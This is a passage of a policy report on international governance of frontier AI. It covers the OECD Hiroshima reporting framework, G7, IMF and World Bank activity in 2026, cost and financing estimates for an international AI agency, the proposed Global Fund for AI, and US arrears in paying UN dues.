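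The format also makes the reports hard to compare. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Some covered the whole company, while others mixed company policy with details of particular models. A third relied heavily on links to other documents, which a company can later change or delete. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than others, although they had the staff to give more.

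The OECD does not review, screen or verify the reports before it publishes them. Each organisation is responsible for the accuracy of its own report, and the OECD states that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. A laboratory could therefore describe a testing programme that hardly existed and stay in the register. In some countries, a false public statement might break consumer protection or securities law, but national authorities would have to deal with that.

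Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, arguing that a company that admitted a weakness could end up below one that hid it. The objection is fair as long as nobody checks the answers. But without ranking or checks, a company gains little from being more careful than its competitors. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies say which parts of a report an outside auditor has examined, and that governments and large customers consider good reports when choosing suppliers.

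Reporting seems to have some value for the companies themselves. Several told the OECD that reporting had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. Customers and journalists can also compare a company's public statement with its later behaviour.

The framework could not easily become the scheme for reporting training runs described in the section on legal texts. Its questions cover an organisation's general practices, and the OECD tells participants to leave out confidential and proprietary information, which would usually include the size and location of an unreleased model's training run. The OECD could contribute its experience in designing questions and its contacts with companies, but the scheme would also need a secure system and a legal duty to report.

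The G7 has also invited more governments to support the process. By August 2026, the Hiroshima Friends Group had 69 countries and the EU as members, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026). Members support the spirit of the process but do not have to make their companies report.

### The G7 turned from adoption to security

In 2025, under Canada's presidency, the G7 concentrated on getting businesses to use AI. Leaders launched an AI Adoption Roadmap at Kananaskis in June, and ministers followed it in December with a plan for small and medium-sized firms. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, calculates that 47% of the commitments in the leaders' Kananaskis declarations concerned digital matters. Given this focus on adoption, the number of commitments is a poor measure of how much the G7 is doing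 about dangerous AI.

Security became more prominent in 2026, largely because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that raised fears of AI-assisted hacking. G7 finance ministers and central bank governors meeting in Paris in May agreed to share more information about such models, according to Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026). On 12 June, three days before the leaders met at Evian, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds. Anthropic shut them down worldwide without advance notice.

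One government used its national powers to issue an order, and users in every other country lost access at once. No G7 commitment has had such an effect on a frontier laboratory. Bitter thinks the order strengthened the other G7 members' wish to depend less on American AI.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined G7 leaders for a working session at Evian. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced US models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). In principle, the scheme could become the kind of incentive Ho and colleagues had in mind, in which countries gain access to technology by accepting common rules. But the United States would control access and could presumably withdraw it, so partners might hesitate to rely on it.

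In their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), G7 leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's opportunities and risks further with regulators, banks and technology companies. They also asked a group of cyber experts to share more information and identify good practice "as appropriate". The statement contained no limits on frontier AI and no new duties for companies.

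In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told his G7 counterparts about a proposed "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before their release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators coordinate financial rules. The Financial Stability Board can work without a treaty because its members already have power over banks at home. Few governments have similar powers over AI developers, so a technology board would probably need new national laws before it could stop a release.

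The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October to discuss frontier AI. France, as chair, said in a statement that AI systems might behave in unintended ways that create cybersecurity problems or lead to a loss of human control, and that malicious people might use them for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The ministers discussed what developers could do about these dangers at every stage, including before release.

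The chair's statement took a cautious approach to institutions, favouring existing work by standards bodies, national AI institutes, the OECD and the Hiroshima framework. 春夏冬 reports that it also mentioned a possible high-level group to coordinate the G7's response, including to a serious and fast-moving development in frontier AI. Four G7 groups, on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs, currently deal with parts of the problem. Ministers considered the high-level group but did not decide to create it. Whether the idea survives will depend largely on the United States, which holds the next presidency.

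The G7 finance ministers have been more specific. At a meeting in Bangkok in October, they approved exercises in which officials will talk through their response to an AI-enabled cyberattack on banks (Sellers, 2026, *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*). Officials had not set a date for the first one, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). The exercises could show whom to call in a crisis and who can order a system offline. They are among the few G7 plans on AI that require neither new laws nor the cooperation of laboratories.

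### The IMF treats AI as an economic and financial risk

The IMF's work on AI began with growth and employment. Its AI Preparedness Index compares countries' digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, giving IMF economists a common starting point for discussing AI with governments. In October 2025, Managing Director Kristalina Georgieva warned that poor countries were falling behind and that people without electricity or internet access "cannot be part of the AI revolution". *Toward a New Multilateralism for AI* (Gundani, 2025) describes this and two IMF working papers from that year, which found that the gains from AI depend heavily on a country's institutions and rules.

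A low score on the index has no legal consequences. It might persuade a finance ministry to spend more on training or networks, and it could in theory affect how investors see a country. But the index measures readiness to benefit from AI, so a country can score well while its laboratories take large risks.

In 2026 the IMF paid much more attention to financial stability. Its October Global Financial Stability Report named an AI-driven fall in markets, cyberattacks and rising government bond yields as the three main risks to the financial system. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) summarises the findings.

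Part of the market risk comes from circular deals, in which one AI company invests in another or lends to it and expects business in return. The IMF reviewed 14 such deals made since 2023, which exchanged about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt for $1.4 trillion in promised revenue. If a company receiving the money got into trouble, its partners could lose both an investment and a customer.

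The IMF recommends tighter limits on borrowing in the AI sector, including higher capital requirements for banks that lend to it. Its aim is to protect lenders from losses, regardless of what AI models can do. If regulators followed this advice, data centres could become more expensive to finance, which could slow the growth of compute a little as a side effect, though the largest technology companies could still pay for many data centres from their own income.

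The report's main evidence on cyberattacks is that in more than 70% of the cases reported so far in 2026, software providers had almost no time to fix a flaw before attackers used it. In 2021, the share was less than half that, and providers typically had close to 300 days. Frontier AI may help both attackers and defenders, and these figures do not show how much of the change it caused. Vamvakidis and Wu call for better incident reporting, tests of banks' defences and closer oversight of the outside companies that banks depend on.

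Georgieva has been blunter than the report. In June 2026 she said that models like Mythos could be used to destroy the financial system and were "just the beginning" (Stan, *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*, 2026). She called for urgent international cooperation on cybersecurity. At the annual meetings in October she warned that the risks of AI could outweigh its economic benefits without safeguards, ethical frameworks and smart regulation (The News International, *IMF chief warns AI risks could outweigh benefits without proper safeguards*, 2026).

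The IMF has called on others to act on AI but does not appear to have sought any authority over AI developers itself. Its recommendations to financial regulators stay within its traditional work. Governments have not offered it a larger role either. In their Evian statement, G7 leaders asked the IMF to strengthen its surveillance of trade and investment imbalances, but they assigned questions about frontier AI to their own finance ministers, central banks and cyber experts.

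In a lecture at the IMF's 2025 annual meetings, President Tharman Shanmugaratnam of Singapore called AI "probably the most complex collective-action challenge we have". He proposed a scientific coalition like the IPCC to monitor its dangers, a role closer to that of the UN's Scientific Panel than to anything the IMF does.

The IMF could still help in a limited way. Its economists regularly meet officials from almost every government, including China's, and its staff understand how problems spread between banks, cloud providers and countries. If the parties to an AI agreement needed estimates of how a sudden shutdown of AI services would affect the world economy, the IMF would be a natural choice to provide them.

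### The World Bank pays for the foundations

The World Bank has stayed further from frontier AI. Its main concern is whether poorer countries have the electricity, internet connections, data and skills to use AI. AI is usually one part of a larger project in digital services, health, education or farming, so it is hard to tell from the Bank's overall lending figures how much it spends on AI. Donors also pay for some of its digital advice through trust funds, which the Bank manages separately from its own lending.

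The Bank has a formal link to the Hiroshima process. CAIDP lists it in the Partners' Community, a group of companies and other organisations that support the Friends Group. Partners help voluntarily, and membership does not require the Bank to put the code of conduct into its loan agreements.

The World Bank's ten environmental and social standards, in force since 2018, cover matters such as working conditions, pollution, land, biodiversity and consultation with local people. If the Bank financed a data centre, the borrower would have to consider the centre's water use and emissions and anyone the project displaced. None of the standards deals specifically with the AI systems that customers might train there.

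The Bank could fill part of this gap by asking operators of the data centres it finances to complete a Hiroshima report and disclose their largest customers. This would be cheap, but it would cover very little frontier AI, because the leading laboratories can raise money privately and mostly train their models in richer countries. It might matter more if falling costs allowed smaller companies to train dangerous systems in countries that borrow from the Bank.

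### China and the frontier laboratories are in different rooms

The table compares the four bodies by what their AI work reaches now, which is often less than their founding treaties would allow.

| Body | Who its AI work covers | Is China inside? | Contact with frontier developers | What happens to those who do not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 47 jurisdictions that had signed up to the AI Principles by 2024 | No, although the G20 welcomed principles based on the OECD's | Indirect, through national policies and laws | Possible criticism |
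| G7 | Its members, and organisations that choose to report under the Hiroshima framework | No | Direct but voluntary; OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have reported in both rounds | Nothing |
| IMF | 191 member states | Yes | Very little; advice to governments and financial regulators | Nothing, unless the advice becomes a loan condition |
| World Bank | Countries and projects that it finances or advises | Yes | Very little | Nothing under the AI code; the Bank can stop a loan if a borrower breaks its terms |

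China belongs to the IMF and World Bank, which have little to do with AI developers, but not to the OECD or G7, which work with them. The OECD could offer its questionnaire to the UN's Global Dialogue, where China takes part, and let governments there change it. This is more realistic than relying on the four bodies' combined membership, because the IMF cannot bring Chinese laboratories into the Hiroshima framework and China is unlikely to adopt a code that the G7 wrote without it.

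The G20 could also bring the two sides together, since the United States and China are both members and it has already adapted one OECD text. But in September 2026, under the US presidency, G20 innovation ministers called on countries not to introduce regulations that would hinder companies' innovation, including in AI, according to Adnkronos' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026). A cap on training runs would deliberately hinder such innovation, so its supporters would first have to persuade the same governments to make an exception for frontier AI.

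## Budget comparisons: what an AI regime would cost and how it could be financed

An international body that assessed the evidence on AI, coordinated governments and enforced common standards might cost between $105 million and $1.05 billion a year. The range is wide because it is based on the budgets of organisations that do similar work in other fields. The upper figure is less than a third of the UN's regular budget and less than four large technology companies together invest every day. Raising this amount would be easier than securing funding that governments and companies cannot withdraw when they dislike what the body does.

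### What comparable organisations spend

*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) reviewed the budgets of 20 international organisations to estimate what an AI organisation would cost. Curl, then a law student at Harvard, grouped them by six functions, based on the models of Maas and Villalobos. Their annual budgets ranged from about $10 million for the IPCC to $3 billion for the International Space Station.

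| Function | Estimated cost per year | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | $5 million to $50 million | IPCC |
| Political coordination | $50 million to $500 million | National AI safety institutes, as a looser alternative |
| Standards enforcement | $50 million to $500 million | IAEA |
| Crisis response | $100 million to $1 billion | World Health Organization (WHO), for health emergencies |
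| Joint research | $1 billion to $10 billion | A US plan to give researchers AI resources, at $2.6 billion over six years |
| Benefit sharing | $1 billion to $10 billion | Gavi; the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria |

These figures are analogies. A proper costing would start with details of the work, such as how many data centres need inspecting, how often, and with what equipment. An existing organisation's budget reflects what its members were willing to pay, which may be more or less than the job requires. Curl calls the budgets imperfect proxies and explains where each comparison is weak.

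The IPCC costs little because its scientists volunteer, but some already call the workload unsustainable. An AI panel has to report more often than the IPCC, so it would probably need to pay its experts. The UN's Scientific Panel now does much of this work. More money would not necessarily improve the panel's forecasts, because researchers have no model of AI progress as well tested as their climate models.

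The cost of political coordination is hard to estimate. In 2024 the British AI safety institute had a budget of £100 million (about $132 million) and its American counterpart had $10 million, although the British institute also set standards and awarded research grants. Governments like to choose their own priorities and spending, which is one reason they may resist paying for a central body.

Curl thinks politics is a bigger obstacle to enforcement than money. Many companies, research groups and governments develop AI, so inspectors would have to concentrate on the most capable models, made by around 40 companies, or on the hardware. But the United States, Japan and the Netherlands dominate the hardware supply chain and can impose export controls together. They have little reason to hand that power to an international agency, however well funded.

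Benefit sharing could cost less than the comparison with vaccines suggests. Gavi has to buy physical doses, whereas an AI organisation could subsidise access to existing models or adapt them to local needs. The cost would rise quickly if the organisation also had to provide reliable internet connections.

The OECD's entire budget was €352 million in 2024, so $500 million a year would pay for a coordinating body larger than the OECD. The IMF's administrative budget of $1.6 billion is higher than the top estimate for any function except joint research and benefit sharing.

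### What inspectors might cost

The IMF's figures also allow a rough check on the enforcement estimate. The IMF has about 3,100 employees, and its administrative budget works out at roughly $500,000 per employee, including overheads such as offices and travel. At that rate, $50 million would pay for 100 people and $500 million for 1,000.

Keeping two inspectors at each large data centre around the clock would take about ten people per site, allowing for shifts, weekends and leave. A staff of 100 could cover ten sites and a staff of 1,000 could cover 100, but neither would have anyone left to analyse the results or search for hidden facilities. Occasional visits would need far fewer people but would give operators more time between inspections to start a forbidden training run.

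The budget therefore depends heavily on the threshold. A rule that covered only the largest data centres might fit within Curl's range. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which could mean a very large number of sites unless owners moved their chips into shared facilities. The treaty's members would also have to decide whether the owners or the public should pay for the move.

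Meters built into chips could eventually replace some inspectors, but an early budget would have to cover both developing the meters and employing inspectors.

### Adding up the functions

Scientific consensus, political coordination and standards enforcement would together cost between $105 million and $1.05 billion a year. Adding crisis response would raise this to between $205 million and $2.05 billion. An organisation that performed all six functions would cost between $2.2 billion and $22 billion.

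Adding the ranges together probably exaggerates the uncertainty, since the functions are unlikely to all cost their minimum or all cost their maximum. The total also leaves out savings from sharing offices and staff. A single organisation need not perform all six functions, as the OECD and the UN already do some of the scientific and coordinating work.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). That is about $2 billion a day, roughly the upper estimate of what evidence, coordination, enforcement and crisis response would cost for a whole year. Some of the companies' spending is unrelated to AI, but excluding it would hardly change the comparison.

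Oversight would therefore cost little compared with what the industry spends, but a joint laboratory that tried to compete with the industry would be expensive. The top estimate for joint research, $10 billion a year, equals about five days of the four companies' capital spending. This is a serious difficulty for the framework convention proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, which would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop some of the riskier systems. Either the laboratory would need far more than $10 billion a year, or its members would have to slow the private companies down.

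Curl thinks a narrower research programme is more realistic. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI was producing cutting-edge work while spending only about $30 million a year on computing. Research on risks can also be relatively cheap, because scientists can often test and adjust existing models without training new ones.

### Dividing a $300 million budget

If governments created an AI agency with a budget of $300 million a year and divided the cost by the UN scale of assessments, the United States would pay 22%, China 20% and Japan 6.9%. The table shows what happens if either or both of the two largest contributors stay out and the remaining members cover the gap in proportion to their shares.

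| Member | Everyone joins | United States stays out | United States and China stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $66 million | None | None |
| China | $60 million | $76.9 million | None |
| Japan | $20.7 million | $26.5 million | $35.7 million |
| A country on the minimum rate | $3,000 | About $3,800 | About $5,200 |

If the United States stayed out, China would pay almost 26% of the budget, above the UN's 22% ceiling. If the agency applied that ceiling, China would pay $66 million and the other members would have to pay the remaining $11 million of its share. China might accept a larger share if it also gained influence, but that could make the United States even less likely to join later.

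None of these amounts would strain a large economy. The US share would be less than a tenth of what the United States owes for the UN's regular budget in 2026. Governments might still refuse to pay for political reasons, as the UN's unpaid dues show. An agency that expected both leading powers to join would need a plan for the first year one of them did not pay.

### Linking dues to AI

Curl argues that an organisation should base its dues on something related to its work, so that members who benefit more also pay more. The International Maritime Organization bases dues partly on the tonnage of each member's merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization uses each member's share of trade. A joint AI research body could use the number of researchers from each country. If CERN did the same, Italy would pay more than Germany, despite having a smaller economy, because Italians make up 16.1%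 of CERN's personnel and Germans 9.3%.

The most obvious way to divide an inspectorate's budget is by each member's share of the AI compute under inspection. A country with 60% of that compute would pay $180 million of a $300 million budget, nearly three times the most that any member would pay under the UN's ceiling. This seems fair, because countries with more data centres create more work for inspectors. But those countries might see inspection as a burden, and they would then be paying the largest share for a service they wanted less than other members did.

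Dues based on compute would also give governments a financial reason to understate how much compute they have. Inspectors could catch some underreporting, but a new agency would have to charge its first dues before it had inspected anyone. It could avoid this problem by using the UN scale for the first few years. Curl also suggests capping each member's dues and, to give developing countries more influence, not tying voting rights to payments. CERN gives each member one vote regardless of what it pays.

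Some members will at times be unable to pay. In 2011, during its debt crisis, Greece faced a choice between paying CERN and funding its own research institutes. CERN temporarily suspended Greece's fees and let it remain a member. An AI agency would need reserves to offer similar help, particularly since much of its legitimacy would depend on poorer countries.

International organisations can penalise members that are able to pay but refuse. The UN suspended Lebanon's vote in 2023, and the ITU can stop providing technical help to members in arrears. Curl suggests that an AI organisation might suspend access to meetings, model evaluations, compute or emergency assistance. Withholding compute is a reasonable penalty, but withholding emergency assistance is much riskier because an AI-enabled cyberattack or a dangerous pathogen could spread to countries that had paid.

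### Money that donors can withdraw

Voluntary contributions are easier to raise because donors choose the amount and purpose. Many international organisations now rely on them. They made up more than 75% of the WHO's annual budget when Curl wrote, and 95% of the International Organization for Migration's 2024 budget.

An organisation that depends on donors risks becoming reluctant to upset them. Some observers thought the WHO was slow to declare COVID-19 an emergency because it feared losing Chinese contributions. This is difficult to prove, since the WHO could have had other reasons to hesitate. An AI inspectorate would face the same suspicion whenever it cleared a laboratory in a country that helped fund it.

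Curl therefore recommends that an AI organisation be able to perform its core functions without voluntary contributions. For a $300 million agency, this would mean paying for inspectors, analysts and secure computer systems from dues or compulsory fees. Donors could still pay for extra reports or training courses, which the agency could cancel without weakening its inspections.

Earmarking needs its own rules, partly because staff who raise and account for dozens of small grants have less time for their main work. Curl endorses three safeguards proposed by the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas. Each project should have a minimum number of donors, no donor should pay more than a set share of a programme's cost, and the organisation should decide in advance which restrictions it will accept. A donor could then support tests of cyberattack capabilities in general, for example, but could not insist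 that the agency test only Chinese models.

### Charging the companies

An AI organisation could also earn some of its own money. ISO received nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on standards that its members sold. In 2024 the ITU covered 20.9% of its budget from sources such as publication sales and filing fees for radio services.

Curl suggests compulsory audits for AI. If the 45 or so companies able to build their own foundation models (large general-purpose systems) each paid $200,000 a year, the organisation would collect $9 million. Companies of this size can afford that. By comparison, publicly traded US companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a financial reporting law.

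But $9 million would cover only 3% of a $300 million budget. To pay for the whole agency, the 45 companies would have to contribute about $6.7 million each. The largest could easily afford this, but a small developer might stop building its own models. A fee that rose with compute use would be fairer and would match the inspectors' workload more closely.

Companies that pay their own inspectors may expect gentle treatment. A compulsory fee reduces this risk because a company cannot withhold it after a bad result or choose a more lenient inspector. The agency would still depend on member states to pass laws requiring the audits and to collect the money from companies that refused to pay. A fee agreed only by the G7 countries would not apply to Chinese developers that did not sell in those countries.

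### Philanthropic money for an interim institution

A foundation can approve a grant in weeks, while governments can take years to agree on a budget. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) proposes that one or more philanthropists give tens of millions of dollars to start an institution immediately. The money would pay for 50 to 60 experts working in one place for three years.

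The experts would help legislators anywhere in the world draft compatible AI laws. They would also work out the details of a licensing system, coordinate the bodies that write technical standards, and support research in areas such as health and climate. The institution would have no authority over anyone. Its founders would eventually hand it over to the UN, ideally within three years, along with a record of what had worked.

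A budget of $30 million over three years looks affordable. It would come to $10 million a year, about the same as the IPCC's budget. Harris and Deb estimate that US private foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy.

Harris and Deb's main precedent is Ted Turner's promise of $1 billion to the UN in 1997, when the United States was withholding more than that in dues. Turner wanted to clear the American debt, but the money went instead to UN causes through a new United Nations Foundation, which later attracted hundreds of millions of dollars from other donors. UN officials help decide how to spend the money, and Harris and Deb suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

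The Gates Foundation's support for the WHO is a more troubling example. In 2018–2019 it gave $531 million, or roughly 9% of the WHO's budget. Only the United States gave more, at $893 million, or about 15%. Funding on that scale gives a private foundation strong influence over global health even without a vote. The foundation may use that influence well, but nobody elected it and member states cannot remove it.

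Harris and Deb acknowledge that philanthropic wealth "is never apolitical" and say checks on the donors will be critical, but they give little detail about those checks. A single large gift would also conflict with Daugirdas's limits on how much one donor can provide. Deb was a managing director at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that funds work on AI, so he knew the field well but also belonged to the group whose role he wanted to expand.

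Speed was the strongest argument for donor funding in 2024, but it has lost some force now that the UN has its own scientific panel and a yearly dialogue. There is still a case for using donor money to help draft laws or prepare audit methods, which governments could later adopt or reject. Using it for inspections would be much harder to justify, because a donor might own shares in a company under investigation.

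### The Global Fund for AI

The UN has concentrated on raising money for benefit sharing. The proposed Global Fund for AI would pool money to help poorer countries build a basic capacity to use AI. In the Global Digital Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*), a request that excluded compulsory dues from the start.

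The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, which Guterres presented in July 2025, found that 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024. Governments had announced large investments, including a planned $60 billion fund for Africa, but several announcements left the source of the money unclear. Even if the African fund reached every country on the continent, 48 vulnerable countries in other regions might receive nothing.

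His report sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity. Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and internet connections, little data and few experts. Tier 1 countries have some computing power, often at universities, and are trying out AI in areas such as health and farming. Tier 2 countries have national data centres and new AI companies, tier 3 countries use AI widely, and tier 4 countries build their own foundation models.

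A country's tier affects what kind of money it can attract. Private investors have little interest in countries in tiers 0 and 1 because the returns are too low for the risk, so these countries depend mostly on grants, aid and their own tax revenue. As they advance, development banks and then private investors become more willing to fund them. The fund would therefore concentrate on tiers 0 and 1, paying for skills, compute, data, AI models and a national strategy.

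Guterres estimated that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. That is between $250 million and $1.5 billion a year, around the bottom of Curl's range for benefit sharing. The report does not give the number of countries in the group. If the fund divided the money equally among all 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, each would receive between $11 million and $33 million in total. This might pay for training and a modest national AI centre but would not bring a country close to the frontier.

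A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, representatives of recipient countries and others would guide the fund. Independent experts would assess proposals, and the fund would publish its contributions and decisions. It could close once it had met its goals. These protections are sensible, but donors would still sit on the committee and could decide whether to give again.

The fund would also do little to persuade countries to accept limits on frontier AI. Guterres wants it to respond to countries' needs and respect national ownership, and he does not make grants conditional on joining an AI agreement. Governments would have to add that condition to use the money as an incentive. Some of the poorest countries might then lose help because of a dispute over training runs they could not afford.

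### Small percentages, bonds and debt relief

Governments and foundations would provide most of the Global Fund's money. Guterres also suggested that large technology platforms donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions, which would be one to five cents on a $100 purchase.

To raise $3 billion, the platforms would need $30 trillion of transactions at a rate of 0.01%, or $6 trillion at 0.05%. Spread over four years, that is between $1.5 trillion and $7.5 trillion a year. The report does not define which transactions are relevant, so it is impossible to tell how many companies would have to take part.

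One of Guterres's models is an airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health organisation. That averages about $130 million a year, a rate at which raising $3 billion would take more than 20 years. Governments required airlines to collect the charge, whereas the technology platforms would be donating, so any platform could refuse and leave the cost to its competitors. A compulsory levy would be more reliable, but it would need national laws and would go beyond the voluntary options that governments had requested.

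Cryptocurrency exchanges could make similar contributions. They have the same freedom to refuse, and the fund would also have to guard against money from dubious sources.

Bonds could make money for an AI regime available sooner, as they have for Gavi. Governments make legally binding pledges to pay Gavi over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank helps turn those pledges into bonds. Investors buy the bonds, Gavi can spend the proceeds on vaccines immediately, and the governments' later payments go to the bondholders. The scheme nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years.

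Donors still have to repay the money raised by the bonds, with interest. The bonds suit vaccines well because early spending can prevent deaths and stop a disease from spreading. They also make sense for electricity supplies and buildings that will last for decades. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so donors who financed them with a 20-year bond would still be paying long after the chips had lost most of their value.

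Debt relief is another possibility. A creditor might cancel $50 million of a country's debt if its government agreed to spend the same amount on data, training and computing. This would let the government invest at home instead of sending the money abroad. The swap would help less if the country had already stopped repaying, because the government would then have to find $50 million it had not been spending. Countries with little debt would gain little, however poor they were.

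The fund could also pay grants in stages as countries met agreed targets, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. The Global Fund has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. Targets protect donors against waste, but countries in tier 0 have few officials who could write proposals and measure results. These countries might need some of the money before they could show any progress.

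Companies could contribute services as well as cash. Guterres mentions compute credits and training, which companies could provide at cost or below market rates in exchange for access to new markets and skilled workers. The Center on International Cooperation has proposed a voluntary trust fund or credit mechanism, connected to regional centres that share computing power. Credits would cost little for a company with spare capacity, but they could leave a government dependent on that company's systems once the free period ended.

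### Pledges since February 2026

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund, the top of his earlier range. He called it less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). That is true only of the very largest companies, those with annual revenue above $300 billion. He also presented the fund as good business for AI companies because it would create new customers.

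Five months later, at a conference in Shanghai, Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund. He also announced that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network to share training and expertise. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), a reprint of the UN's own account, mentions no financial pledges. Nominating a centre commits a government to much less than paying into a common fund, because the government can use an existing institution and keep control of its budget.

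Xinhua reported no sums or donors from the Barbados summit in November, although the summit called for more investment. A summit on this subject was an obvious place to announce a large contribution, so the fund is probably still far from its target.

The UN's existing fund for digital work has raised little. By March 2026, more than two years after it started, donors had committed a total of $8.6 million, according to the Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). That is less than the IPCC spends in one year, and it covers digital infrastructure and open-source software as well as AI governance. The fund is now seeking money for the Scientific Panel and to help people from developing countries travel to the Global Dialogue. The $3 billion target is about 350 times the $8.6 million committed.

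Donors have been more generous to projects outside the UN's pooled funds. Current AI, a foundation that supports AI projects in the public interest, is backed by France, other governments, companies and philanthropists. It was due to start with $400 million and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025). At a UN summit in 2024, Google announced its own $120 million fund for AI education, according to The Decoder's *Google commits $120 million to global AI education*.

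The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have a separate "AI 10 Billion Initiative" for Africa, according to NextBillion's *The African Development Bank Group and the United Nations Development Programme* (2026). Such projects may help some of the same countries, but they also compete for donors. A company with its own fund can choose the recipients and take the credit, while the steering committee would decide where a contribution to the Global Fund went.

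A voluntary fund of $3 billion is possible. Donor countries have pledged an initial $3.9 billion to the Global Environment Facility for the four years from July 2026, according to GreentechLead's *Global Environment Facility secures $3.9 billion pledge*. But this was the facility's ninth fundraising round, so governments already knew how it worked and expected the request. The Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries cope with climate change, is also well established, but it had attracted only about $50 million in new pledges at the November 2026 climate conference by the time of Lee's report, *Adaptation Fund Mobilizes $50 Million* (2026).

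## Payment records: whether governments fund what they create

Any government that joins an AI control regime would have to promise to help pay for it. The UN's payment records are good evidence of how reliable such promises are, because members already have a legal duty to pay their dues. Most eventually pay in full, but many pay late. The United States, which owes the largest share, paid nothing into the regular budget in 2025, according to UN officials cited by The Express Tribune (2026).

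### A smaller budget with thousands fewer posts

On 30 December 2025, the General Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026. That was $270 million, or about 7%, less than the 2025 budget, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* gives the cut as 15%. That percentage fits Guterres's revised proposal of $3.24 billion, which the United Nations published before its usual adjustment for changes in costs.

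The effect on staff was larger. The UN's controller said the budget would abolish 2,900 positions, and by October 2026 the Secretariat had lost 3,116 regular budget posts, according to Global Issues' *'Need for UN has never been greater,' UN chief says* (2026). Guterres has proposed cutting another $40.8 million, or 1.2%, in 2027. Global Issues gives the new total as $3.3 billion, but $3.45 billion minus $40.8 million is $3.41 billion, so the two totals probably cover slightly different things.

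The United States praised the 2026 UN budget as "leaner" and said it expected more reforms in the next two budgets. At the time, it was more than $1 billion behind on its dues. Other governments objected to withholding dues to get reform. In the budget debate, Singapore's delegate, speaking for a group of South-East Asian countries, said that members who deliberately withheld their contributions had set the UN up for failure.

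### The United States paid in September but still owes $4.26 billion

The US still owed the UN $4.26 billion on 30 September 2026, after a large payment that month. Of this, $2.95 billion was for peacekeeping and $1.31 billion for the regular budget. Legis1 took these figures from an updated edition of the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026), a short briefing for Congress.

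In August the US State Department told Congress it planned to pay $725 million towards the UN's regular budget and $125 million for peacekeeping in Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo, according to AP's *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026). The UN received the $725 million on 15 September, and its spokesman Farhan Haq confirmed the payment the next day, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). It had received another $102 million for peacekeeping a few days earlier.

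These payments hardly changed the total the United States owed. On 30 April it owed $2.04 billion for the regular budget and $2.25 billion for peacekeeping, according to Legis1, or $4.28 billion altogether. Five months later, after paying $827 million, it owed only about $20 million less, presumably because new peacekeeping bills had arrived.

The regular budget did slightly better. The United States had also paid about $160 million in February, according to Arab News' *US pays about $160m of the nearly $4 billion it owes* (2026), which brought its payments for the year to about $885 million. UN officials put its 2026 dues at $767 million, slightly above an exact 22% of the budget, so about $118 million was left to reduce older debts. At that rate, the United States would need about 11 years to clear the remaining $1.31 billion.

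Part of the US debt to the UN comes from a 1994 law in which Congress capped US payments at 25% of the peacekeeping budget. The UN now charges the United States 26.15%. On a budget of $5.1 billion, the gap adds nearly $60 million a year to the debt, and it has added more than $1 billion over time. The United States also withholds $153.4 million for political reasons, including $10.6 million meant for the Human Rights Council, according to *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The US government says it owes much less than the UN claims.

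A shortage of money does not explain the rest. In February 2026 President Trump signed a spending bill that included $3.1 billion for dues to the UN and other international organisations. His ambassador to the UN, Michael Waltz, said the coming payments were partly a response to UN reforms. Late payment therefore gives a large contributor leverage it would lose by paying on time.

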